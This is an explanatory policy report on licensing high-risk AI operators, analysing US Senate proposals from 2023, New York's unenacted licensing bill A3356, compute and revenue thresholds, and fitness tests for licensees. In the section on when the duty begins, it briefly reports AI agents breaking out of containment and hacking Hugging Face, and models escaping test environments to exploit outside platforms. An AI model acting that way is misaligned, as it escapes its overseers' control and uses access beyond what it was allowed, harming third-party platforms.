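# Licensing High-Risk AI Operators: Designing the Licence and Choosing the Agency That Issues It

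## What an AI operator's licence is and who has proposed one

An AI operator's licence is government permission that a company must get before it can legally run a high-risk artificial intelligence system. Some designs require the permission before the company builds the system. Governments already license doctors, banks and nuclear plants, and since 2023 legislators, researchers and AI executives in the United States have proposed doing the same for companies whose software could cause serious harm. "High-risk" has no settled meaning, as some proposals define it by how powerful a system is and others by what people use it for.

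The most detailed proposal is a New York bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which has not become law. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* notes that the state enacted a safety law for developers of advanced AI in 2025. As of December 2026, that law is about to take effect; it relies on disclosure and requires no licence. Federal officials approved releases of AI models during 2026, though no federal statute creates a licence.

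### Licence, registration, approval, certification, liability

Suppose a small company in Buffalo, Larkfield, has written a program that reads hospital scans and recommends treatment. Legislators could regulate Larkfield in several ways, and people in this debate often call more than one of them a "licence".

Registration is the lightest requirement. Larkfield tells a state office its name, its address and what the program does, and carries on with its business. It may face a fine if it doesn't file or files false information, but the office normally can't refuse to register it. The main benefit is a list of operators, so that officials know whom to call when a hospital reports a series of bad diagnoses.

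Under a licensing system, Larkfield must apply and wait for a decision before any hospital switches the program on. Officials may refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes with conditions, and they may withdraw it later. They usually judge the applicant by who runs the company, whether those people are competent and honest, and whether they have the money to do the job properly. A company that loses its licence has to stop operating, even if nobody has yet shown that its program hurt a patient.

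Product approval applies to the program rather than to the company. Officials test the scan reader and permit its sale, but that approval does not cover Larkfield's next product, and may not cover next year's version of this one. A regulator might find the program sound but the directors dishonest, or might trust the company without ever examining its software.

Under voluntary certification, an auditor checks Larkfield against a published standard and issues a certificate. Larkfield may sell without one, though a cautious hospital might refuse to buy. A New York bill from July 2026 takes up a related idea, third-party verification that AI developers comply with transparency and safety requirements. FastDemocracy's *A 11636* shows that the bill has been in committee since the day it was introduced. If a statute requires a certificate before sale and lets the certifier refuse it, the certificate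 is in effect a licence or a product approval.

Liability applies only after something has gone wrong. A patient whom the program misdiagnosed sues, and a court decides whether Larkfield must pay. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care beforehand, and no official has to predict what will go wrong. But damages deter only where someone can trace the injury to the company and the company can afford the judgment, and a single large judgment might bankrupt a firm of Larkfield's size.

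The argument for a licence is strongest where the harm would be too large to pay for or impossible to undo. But licensing delays every applicant, including the many that would have hurt nobody, and officials have to judge danger in advance, often with little evidence. A legislature can also combine licensing with liability, as it does for doctors, who hold licences but can still be sued by their patients.

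### The proposals of 2023

The idea came before the US Senate twice in the spring of 2023. On 19 April Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, testified on military uses of AI. In his opening statement, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the government should make companies report large computing clusters, large training runs and trained models above a certain size. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, which gives the federal government powers over industry for national defence. His proposal was registration, or close to it, and stopped short of a licence for AI developers.

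Matheny went further when Senator Joe Manchin asked what Congress could learn from its handling of the early internet. "I think we need a licensing regime," he replied. It would cover the models, the computing power that goes into them, and the trained models that developers were releasing for anyone to copy. He said the government should be able to stop tools above a certain size and capability from circulating freely around the world, and to demand security guarantees before they are deployed.

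He cited the risks of cyber weapons, biological weapons, large-scale disinformation, and the theft of models built in the United States for harmless purposes. A court order can't reliably recover a model once a stranger has a copy, so a rule that applies before release addresses that risk better than awarding damages afterwards. But the rule he sketched mainly controls powerful tools and barely addresses the character of the companies that make them. Larkfield's scan reader would probably have fallen below any such threshold.

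The call that drew wider attention came four weeks later, on 16 May, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, appeared alongside him; *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses. Altman's first recommendation was a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away and enforce safety standards. Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and a monitoring agency that could recall products already in use.

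Altman's words suggest a licence for an undertaking, while Marcus's suggest approval of a product, and the discussion did not distinguish the two. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency's licence would certify that a program was safe before deployment, but the agency could revoke it if either the company or the program violated the standards. Pillsbury also reports that Altman thought the agency might sort programs by size, with heavier requirements for larger ones, or by capability, with the strictest rules for models able to persuade, manipulate or influence people. He preferred sorting them by capability.

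Senators received all this warmly, but within days Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the plan to license foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run, was not ready for legislation. That seems fair to the plan as it then stood. Larkfield has to be able to tell from a licensing statute whether it needs a licence, and a threshold worded as the ability to "persuade, manipulate or influence" might cover an advertising tool as easily as a dangerous one.

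In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea more carefully in a paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They treated licensing as one possible means of enforcing safety standards for the most capable models, alongside registration, reporting and stronger powers for regulators, and they distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence gives officials a finished model to test, but it does not cover the theft of a model before deployment or any harm the model causes while its developer is using it internally. A development licence covers that period, but officials must decide whether to grant it before there is a model to examine. They can therefore judge only the company and its plans, and a refusal stops research whose dangers nobody has yet measured.

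Two senators then made licensing the first item in a framework for AI legislation. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, and they announced the framework on 8 September 2023 (Inside Global Tech, 2023). The text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal has the heading "licensing regime" but begins by requiring companies to "register" with an independent oversight body. This is more than registration in the sense used above, because developers would also have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit companies that sought a licence.

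The senators' outline also covered more companies. It applied to sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and to models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Matheny and Altman don't seem to have had Larkfield in mind, but it might well have needed a licence under the senators' high-risk category. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, but Congress has still not enacted a licensing law.

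By then the idea was losing its best-known advocate in the industry. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and, with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, urged a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) compared his two appearances and noted that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Neither his earlier support nor his change of position is evidence of whether licensing would work. An executive whose company could easily afford a licence has more reason than smaller competitors to favour licensing, but that reason weakens if the licence starts to seem likely to delay the company's own releases.

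### The New York licensing bill

Seven weeks after the senators' outline, Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, introduced a full statutory text as bill A8195 on 27 October 2023. Three other members put their names to it. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) gives its last status as "In Assembly Committee", and the final entry in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* is a referral to the Science and Technology committee on 3 January 2024. According to the New York State Assembly's *A08195 Summary*, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the upper house, and both chambers must pass identical text for a bill to become law.

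Vanel introduced the bill again on 27 January 2025 as A3356, with the same three colleagues, and it went to the same committee. The section numbers used from here on are those of A3356, the New York State Assembly's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025). It has four parts:

- Part A defines the terms, gives powers to the state's Department of State, creates an advisory council, and deals with fees, penalties and hearings.
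- Part B, the longest, adds twenty sections on registration, licensing and the duties of companies that hold a licence.
- Part C is an ethical code of conduct, binding on anyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, with or without a licence.
- Part D prohibits certain systems outright, among them autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, subject to an exception for work that the state itself carries out or closely oversees.

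The opening findings warn against "excessive and burdensome regulations" and favour "non-intrusive safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with Part B. Larkfield's program influences diagnosis and treatment, so it is on the bill's list of high-risk systems whatever its size. Section 510 would require Larkfield to register, and the only way to do so is to apply for a licence to operate. The timing is also awkward, because active deployment triggers the duty to register, yet section 511 forbids Larkfield to operate the program without first obtaining a licence. The most likely reading is that section 510 is meant to cover systems already in use, but the bill does not say so explicitly.

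The licence assesses both the company and its products. The Secretary of State, who heads the department, may refuse it after finding fault with the applicant's ethics, experience, character or general fitness. Larkfield would also need approval for its products. Section 512 requires a supplemental licence for each further high-risk system it develops, and section 519 requires written consent before it releases a modification or upgrade that changes how the program makes decisions or gives it new functions. One clause in Part B even allows a company to advertise that it is "licensed as a high-risk advanced artificial intelligence system", which describes the software, not the company.

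The bill also requires certification in some cases. Suppose Larkfield's program connects to another firm's appointment software. Under section 523, that firm would not need a licence so long as its software only supported Larkfield's service, but it would have to get a certificate of compliance from the department before connecting. The bill leaves liability unchanged, since its penalties don't affect existing rights to sue. Nearly all high-risk systems need a licence only to operate. Autonomous weapons are the exception, because section 511 also requires a licence before development.

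Neither version of the bill has reached a vote of the full Assembly. LegiList's *A 3356* shows the current version still in the Science and Technology committee, with its latest action on 7 January 2026. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* lists the 2025–2026 session as adjourned with no date for resuming. In practice that ends A3356, and a sponsor would have to introduce the bill a third time in 2027 for the legislature to consider it again.

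The bill's failure is weak evidence of what legislators think of licensing, because about 96% of New York bills die in committee without ever appearing on an agenda for a vote (New York State Assembly, 2026). Nor does wide interest in the bill necessarily mean support. LegiScan lists A3356 among the state's most monitored bills, but people also track bills they fear.

Proposals have continued elsewhere, some of them much narrower. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (August 2026) is a model law for state legislatures on AI that provides clinical services. It would treat such a system as something like a practitioner, separate from the commercial devices that product regulators handle. There would be three classes of licence, with a further grading by how independently the system acts. A new board or, in an alternative version, an existing state licensing department would run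 the scheme. The law would cover Larkfield if its program counted as a clinical service, but not a company with a far more powerful general-purpose model and no medical business.

### Two departments of state

In A3356, "department" means New York's Department of State and "secretary" means New York's Secretary of State. Neither is part of the US State Department, which handles foreign policy and also licenses arms exports. The New York department registers companies and licenses occupations such as real-estate brokerage and barbering, which makes it a fairly natural place for a state legislator to put a new licence.

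The name covers two separate questions. The first is whether a US state should license a company like Larkfield through the office that already handles company filings and occupational licences, or through an agency that knows more about hospitals, banks or software. The second is whether a foreign ministry should license AI companies at all. Vanel's bill raises only the first question. Matheny's testimony comes closer to the second, because much of what he wanted to control was the movement of powerful models across borders.

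## Deciding which operators need a licence

A company must be able to tell from a licensing law whether it needs a licence. Legislators can base the requirement on the company, the model, or how the model is used.

If the law licenses companies, any business that is above a certain size or trains powerful models needs a licence covering all its work with AI models. Officials can then examine its security, its staff and its experiments with models it never sells. But they have no power over a dangerous program from a business too small to need a licence, and they must supervise a large company's spelling checker in the same way as its most capable model.

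A duty attached to the model applies to any model above a technical threshold, including those built by small developers, and leaves out a large company's harmless products. But nobody can be sure whether a model will cross the threshold until the developer has at least planned its training. Developers also revise their models constantly, so the statute has to define when a revision becomes a new model.

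A duty based on use applies to software that does a particular job, such as diagnosing patients or scoring borrowers. That suits Larkfield's scan reader, because the danger comes from what hospitals do with the results. The approach works badly for general-purpose models, because their developers don't choose what people use them for, and a model with no declared medical use may still advise thousands of sick people.

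### The New York bill's definitions

Under the New York licensing bill, whether an operator needs a licence depends mainly on how the software is used. Section 501 first defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence", then defines which of these systems are "high-risk". The first definition covers chess programs, spam filters and arguably pocket calculators, since arithmetic used to require a person. Almost all software meets it, so the bill's scope depends on the definition of "high-risk".

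A system is high-risk if its capabilities can cause significant harm to people's liberty, or to their emotional, psychological, financial, physical or privacy interests. It is also high-risk if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment. The text from the New York State Assembly then lists ten functions that count in any event:

- causing material harm to people, wildlife or the environment;
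- managing or significantly influencing healthcare, including diagnosis, treatment plans and the storage of patient records;
- driving or guiding vehicles and aircraft whose malfunction would probably endanger people or the environment;
- profiling people psychologically to target advertising, predict behaviour or manipulate their experience of a product;
- managing or creating critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and heating;
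- controlling or significantly affecting financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring;
- assisting or replacing human decisions in the police, the courts, the legislature or any government agency;
- enabling advanced surveillance;
- using or developing autonomous weapons that can act without meaningful human intervention;
- decoding neural or cognitive activity.

Apart from the entries on harm itself and on weapons, only those on transport and finance refer to the consequences of a failure. The list therefore covers a program that files patient records as well as one that chooses a patient's drugs. The wording on intention is also strange, because a system must be "designed to" perform a listed function but counts whether it does so "on purpose or without purpose". The sponsors probably meant to cover foreseeable side effects, and a developer couldn't safely rely on having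 intended the software for something else.

The bill is also somewhat unclear about who decides. Section 501 gives the job of assessing systems to a "director", a term it doesn't define, while section 510 gives it to the Secretary of State. The sponsors probably meant the director of the state's Office of Information Technology Services, who has a seat on the bill's advisory council.

### When the duty begins

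The duty to register arises when a system is in active deployment, meaning that it is doing its intended job in its intended setting. The duty falls on anyone who develops the system in New York, even in part, wherever customers use it. Section 511's ban on operating without a licence covers only operation within the state. So a Buffalo company whose only customers are in Ohio would have to apply for a New York licence, even though it doesn't need one to operate in Ohio. A Californian company with customers in Buffalo would need the licence but would have no separate duty to register.

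Requiring a licence only at deployment exempts student experiments and abandoned prototypes. It also exempts developers while they test powerful models or use them internally, which events in 2026 made a serious omission. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the New York bill, a model that never leaves its developer may not have an operator, because the bill defines an operator as someone who distributes the system.

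The rules apply earlier to autonomous weapons than to other systems. Before active development starts, the developer must give the secretary the names and addresses of everyone involved, a description of the system and its uses, and a plan for limiting the risks. The secretary may then stop the project. Few such projects could later get a licence, because Part D bans all of them except weapons that can fight unaided but that a person can still stop, and projects under state supervision.

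For everything else, section 510 limits the duty to systems that "more likely than not" meet the high-risk definition. This is the standard of proof in civil cases, where a court decides whether a disputed fact is probably true. Here the facts will seldom be in dispute. Larkfield knows what its program does, but its lawyers are unsure what "significantly influence" means, and a test of probability does little to settle that.

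If an unregistered system only "may" be high-risk, the secretary can also order its creators to stop developing it and to close off access while officials review it. If Larkfield's lawyers put the chance that a new product is high-risk at 40%, Larkfield has no duty to register it, but a binding order could still take it out of every hospital.

The department then holds a hearing to settle the classification. It normally gives at least fifteen days' notice and decides on the preponderance of the evidence. Members of the public may comment, and the hearing officer must protect trade secrets as far as practicable. If the department finds that the system is high-risk, its creators must stop developing and using it until they have registered. Those who knowingly failed to register risk punitive fines, and the secretary may bar the people involved from holding a licence in future. Most companies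 in doubt would probably pay the application fee rather than risk these penalties.

### Four systems under the definitions

| System | How it becomes high-risk | Operator | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model that Larkfield sells to a hospital | Influences healthcare | Larkfield | Yes for Larkfield, probably not for the hospital |
| Advertising profiler | Profiles people psychologically | The company that develops and sells it | Yes, unless the bill bans it |
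| General chatbot | Influences healthcare, assists government staff, or can cause significant harm | The company that develops and offers it | Almost certainly |
| Open-weight model on a hosting platform | As for the chatbot | The platform or the developer, depending on what counts as source code | Yes, but it is unclear who must apply |

The triage model ranks emergency patients by urgency. Larkfield is the operator because it sells the model and controls its development. The hospital does neither, but section 511 forbids any person to "operate" a high-risk system without a licence, and a hospital that runs the model every night operates it in the ordinary sense of the word. It is more sensible to read the bill as requiring a licence only from Larkfield, because a customer who has never seen the source code can hardly ask the secretary's permission to change it. A court could still rule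 that the hospital needs a licence too, and one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

The answer changes if the hospital does more than buy the system. If it retrains the model on its own patients' records, it may be developing the system "in part", which is enough to require registration. If it builds its own model and keeps it in-house, it has to register even though it distributes nothing and so isn't an operator. Even on the narrower reading, the bill omits the hospital's decisions about which scores send a patient back to the waiting room and whether a nurse may overrule them. Those decisions can hurt patients as easily as a flaw in the model.

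The list names psychological profiling for targeted advertising, which seems to cover the advertising profiler, though its seller might argue that guessing a shopper's interests from past purchases isn't psychological. Section 530 is a worse problem for the seller. It bans systems that predict a person's behaviour and react in ways that compromise the person's financial or psychological interests "without legal justification". A profiler that raises the price for shoppers it expects to pay more might fall under that ban, and the secretary can't license a banned system for ordinary commercial use. Running the same program might therefore require a licence or be a felony, depending on a phrase the bill doesn't define. Courts may treat such loose wording as a legal defect in itself.

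The list doesn't mention chatbots, but people ask them about symptoms, and an official who drafts a decision with one is using it for government decision-making. Even without those uses, a chatbot can clearly harm someone's emotional interests, so its developer would be unwise not to apply for a licence. Section 523 also requires a licence for any outside system that draws new high-risk capabilities from a licensee's system, so a two-person start-up that turned the chatbot into a medical adviser would need its own.

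The largest gap concerns open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download. The bill treats the hosting platform as the operator of "publicly accessible code", which it defines as software whose source code is available to the public. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, and many developers publish them while keeping the training code private. The developer would remain the operator if a court decided that weights are not publicly accessible code, but if they are, Hugging Face would be the operator of every high-risk model that strangers upload to it. It would then have a licensee's duties for software that it neither wrote nor understands in detail.

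The platform rule has a practical motive, since a platform has an address and can take a file down, while the person who uploaded it may be anonymous. But the rule doesn't fit the bill's other sections, which require developers to register and to get a supplemental licence for each additional system they develop. A platform develops none of the models it hosts, so it might need a licence for the first high-risk model and none for later ones. The person who published the model can still be prosecuted, because section 518 makes it a crime to let high-risk source code spread beyond control without the secretary's written authority.

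### Thresholds of computing power and revenue

Those definitions don't depend on how powerful the model is, and the size of the business affects its fee but not whether it has to apply. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most capable models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and those laws use both model power and business size to decide who is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as the inspiration for the other two and lists which companies to cover among the first decisions the state must make in implementing it.

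California's SB 53 covers developers that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold is based on operations because models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust the model after its initial training. Heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

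New York's RAISE Act, the disclosure law of 2025, now uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 instead counted a company as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The change matters for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, because a spending test would cover it and a revenue test would not.

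ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare its purpose and sector.

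The compute licence would cover far more than the companies usually called "frontier". About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, can perform 10^17 operations per second, so a university cluster might meet the threshold. A data centre running at that speed would need a little over three years (10^8 seconds) to perform 10^25 operations. Such a low threshold makes sense only as a way to stop a developer from splitting one large training run across many small centres.

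ControlAI's application licence is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for one narrow use. Approval would be automatic for applications that resemble licensed ones and add no significant capability, so Larkfield might well qualify if it built on another company's licensed model. ControlAI also has a version of its proposal for other countries, with the same three licences. In both versions, some prohibitions apply even below the thresholds. One of them covers AI systems that improve other AI systems and, read literally, would forbid a good deal of ordinary software work.

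### What Anthropic's figures do to the thresholds

Developers usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders have had little chance to check whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models used, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

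The figures include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, so they can be compared with SB 53's threshold. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside that law's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify it, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models having passed that level. But the duty to publish a safety report before release applies to each new frontier model, so the law can cover Anthropic without requiring a report for most of the models it releases.

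If the threshold in a disclosure law mistakenly leaves out Anthropic, the public loses some information, but the same threshold in a licensing law would mean the company could release some of the most capable models in the world without anyone's permission.

McCandlish said that Anthropic had always regarded 10^26 as a starting point, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. He expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The lower figure would also cover other companies. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., October 2026) reported an objection from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. He argued that a bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would "eventually sweep in most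 of Silicon Valley".

Both men may be right. As training methods improve, a given level of capability takes fewer operations, so dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile computing power gets cheaper, and ordinary companies rise above it. If better methods halved the necessary operations each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below 10^25 in the fourth year. If methods improved threefold each year, that would happen soon after the second. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore keep such models covered for a few years at most. A revenue or spending test for the company partly answers Sacks's objection, since it exempts most start-ups however cheap computing becomes.

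A lower compute threshold would not have solved every problem with SB 53. McCandlish blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but according to Pho, the state's position is that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody might have gone unreported even if the law had covered the model.

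### Regulating the company or the model

Another measure of the model might work better than counting operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan was replying to that proposal for voluntary limits, but his evidence also applies to any law that would use loss to decide who needs a licence.

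IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A licensing threshold set between those two losses would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

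This is the best argument for regulating the company. Most of the difference between those models came from the developer's work after pretraining, and the developer may do more of it next month on an approved model. A licence for the company covers that work without anyone having to decide whether the result is a new model. It also covers thefts and internal accidents, which a deployment licence does not. California's November 2026 recommendations lean towards this approach. The Governor proposes that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and that the state have the power to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

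Company-wide rules rest on the assumption that only large companies can build the most dangerous models, and the same evidence makes that assumption less reliable. If a leading model now takes fewer than 10^26 operations to train, more companies can afford to build one, and a company's size becomes a poorer guide to the danger its models pose. Open weights add to the problem because a small team can start with a model that someone else paid to train. backslashN drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and feared that an amount of computing power too small to monitor may soon be enough to be dangerous.

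Regulators who follow others' lead see that objection as a reason to return to licensing by model, but a model-based licence also struggles to cover the same small team. Nobody knows what the team's model can do until somebody tests it, and a team that stays below the compute threshold has no reason to report the model to an official. Company-wide licensing is still better for the largest developers, provided the law can also reach a small company with a dangerous model.

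### What a workable scope clause would contain

The clause would first require a licence from any company that develops general-purpose models and whose revenue or annual spending on AI, including that of its affiliates, exceeds a stated amount. The spending test would cover rich laboratories that have no products. The requirement would apply to internal use as well as release. The amount is a political judgement, but the $500 million in revenue and $100 million in computing costs that New York legislators have already considered are reasonable starting points.

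Smaller developers would only have to register, perhaps once they used 10^25 operations to train a model, and report the actual count, because public estimates have proved unreliable. They would also have to test for a short list of dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, and a model that had one would need a licence before release. If computing gets cheaper and many more start-ups pass the threshold, as Sacks predicts, most of them would only have to register and test their models. The agency would need the power to change the threshold by regulation, since a legislature is unlikely to revise it every year.

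Specialised systems such as Larkfield's need a separate test based on use. The New York bill's list of ten functions is a fair first draft, but each entry should cover a system only if it makes or substantially changes a decision and a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Larkfield's triage model would still need a licence, but software that only stores patient records would not. A chatbot would not need one just because a clerk had used it to draft a letter. The advertising profiler might not need one either, unless legislators regard manipulation as a serious injury, in which case they should define it.

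The clause should also use only one meaning of "operate". The developer would hold the licence, and a hospital that buys the system would have its own shorter list of duties, such as keeping a nurse in charge of the final decision. A hospital that retrained the model in a way that changed its decisions would take on the developer's duties for that version. Hosting platforms would have to identify anyone who uploads a high-risk model and to remove files on a lawful order, but they would not need a licence for other people's models.

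Companies unsure whether they need a licence need an answer before they launch. The New York bill lets the department issue declaratory rulings, which could provide one, but sets no deadline for them. A deadline of, say, sixty days would help, as would letting a company keep an existing system running while it awaits a ruling, unless officials identify an urgent danger. A team that secretly trains a dangerous model below the registration threshold would still escape the licensing system until someone discovered the model.

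## Deciding who is fit to hold a licence

Once Larkfield knows it needs a licence, officials must decide whether to give it one. Under the New York bill, they judge mainly the people who run the company. The wording of this test seems to come largely from a law on lenders.

### An application under the New York bill

Larkfield applies in writing and under oath, on a form that the Secretary of State designs, and pays a fee. Under Section 513, in the text from the New York State Assembly, the form must include Larkfield's name and address, the date and place of its incorporation, and the home and business addresses of all its principals and officers and of each member of an ethics board that it must set up. Larkfield must also describe all the program's known general uses, including any it plans to add.

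Officials learn little from this last item, because the bill defines a "use case" as a broad category. Larkfield could probably write "recommending treatment from hospital scans" without mentioning how often the program is wrong. Section 513 doesn't require test results, source code, a security plan or accounts, although the secretary could add them to the form. Knowingly making a false statement is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison, or both.

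The form also omits the company's owners. Section 506 requires later rules to ensure that applicants disclose "all material owners and interest holders", but doesn't define "material". The form omits directors too, unless they count as principals, even though section 503 requires the secretary to keep a record of their names.

The department then reviews the application "substantively", a word the bill doesn't explain. The advisory council may recommend granting the licence or suggest changes, but its advice isn't binding. Four of the council's members come from the AI industry and could be Larkfield's competitors.

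Once the application is complete, the secretary either issues the licence or refuses it based on "ethics, experience, character and general fitness". To refuse, the secretary must find that these qualities in Larkfield or anyone associated with it don't "command the confidence of the community" or justify a belief that the business will be honest, fair and efficient. A rejected applicant gets back its licence fee but not the investigation fee. The bill sets no deadline for the decision.

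Section 513 doesn't make the first licence depend on whether the program is safe. The secretary can't license a system that Part D bans, and the bill's code of conduct calls for systems to be robust, secure and reliable, which officials might treat as part of "ethics". Under section 519, when a company rewrites its source code, the secretary must examine the new code "in the same manner as a new application". This suggests that the sponsors expected the original code to be examined too, but section 513 doesn't require it. If Larkfield's program missed one tumour in five and its directors were honest and experienced, the secretary would struggle to justify a refusal. The department has wide rule-making powers and could add a safety test by regulation, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

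The same gap affects the supplemental licence that Larkfield would need for a second high-risk program, such as one that calculates drug doses. Section 512 applies the same procedure, so officials would investigate the same directors and learn only the broad uses of the new program. The section doesn't apply to individuals, so a programmer who held a licence in her own name could argue that her existing licence covered her second system.

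### Wording from banking and cannabis law

The bill's ground for refusing a licence closely follows section 556 of New York's Banking Law, which covers companies that lend people money to pay insurance premiums. The New York State Senate's *Action by superintendent on application* (2014) contains the same sentence, with "financial responsibility" instead of "ethics", and the same rule about keeping the investigation fee. Several of the bill's later headings, such as "License provisions and posting" and "Investigations and examinations", match those in the New York State Senate's *Insurance Premium Finance Agencies*, the contents list for that part of the Banking Law.

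Drafters often borrow from older statutes, and officials and courts at least know how to read the words. The sponsors' omissions are a bigger problem. Section 556 gives the superintendent of financial services, who heads DFS, ninety days to decide. It also treats every stockholder, officer and director of a corporation as part of the applicant. The bill has neither rule, and it has no counterpart to the Banking Law's section on changes in control. Someone the secretary would have rejected could therefore buy Larkfield a month after it got its licence. The secretary could revoke the licence after learning of the sale, but Larkfield would have no express duty to report it.

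Other passages appear to come from the Cannabis Law. Its section 13, which FindLaw reproduces, has the same words about disclosing material owners and keeping officials with a financial interest out of licensing decisions. The department's "discretion to issue or refuse to issue" a licence matches the first power in the New York State Senate's *Powers and duties of the cannabis control board* (2024). A rule against moving cannabis between states has become a rule against using unlicensed AI "from this state to other states and from other states into this state", though this wording suits physical goods better than online services.

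*N.Y. Cannabis Law Section 101*, published by Public.Law, lets the board refuse an applicant whose managers lack good character or the necessary experience, or whose facilities are inadequate. The sponsors didn't borrow these grounds. A test of facilities would have been useful, because a company with honest directors is still a poor choice to hold a dangerous model if its data centre is badly protected.

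### What a fitness test can show

A fitness test suits lending because much of the danger comes from the lender. A dishonest company can hide charges or keep payments that belong to someone else, and people who have done this before often leave a record, so New York looks for one. For cheque cashers, the New York State Senate's *Conditions precedent to issuing license; issuance and filing of license; posting license* combines a finding of fitness with fingerprints and a criminal-history check. The New York State Senate's *Action by superintendent on application* allows the state to refuse a sales finance company a licence because an owner, an employee or even the applicant's spouse has previously lost one.

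Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 342* also requires a licensed lender to hold a minimum amount of liquid assets for each location. The state's law on insurance premium finance regulates the loan itself by limiting service charges and setting rules for refinancing and for cancelling a customer's insurance. An official who misjudges a lender's character can still rely on those rules. The AI bill copies the judgement of character but has no equally precise rules about what the software must do.

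Honest and experienced people can also build a dangerous model, because developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced models, gives the example of the drug company S.E. Massengill, which in 1937 sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. A toxicity test would have revealed the danger even if an official had interviewed the directors and found nothing wrong with them.

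Even so, character matters when a company supplies most of the evidence about its own product. Officials need to know whether the applicant has falsified test results or hidden accidents, and whether it employs anyone who can secure a computer network. "Ethics" is too vague a test, and "the confidence of the community" could let officials refuse a licence merely because the company is unpopular. A list of specific grounds for refusal, such as fraud, a revoked licence or a false report to a regulator, would be fairer and easier to apply.

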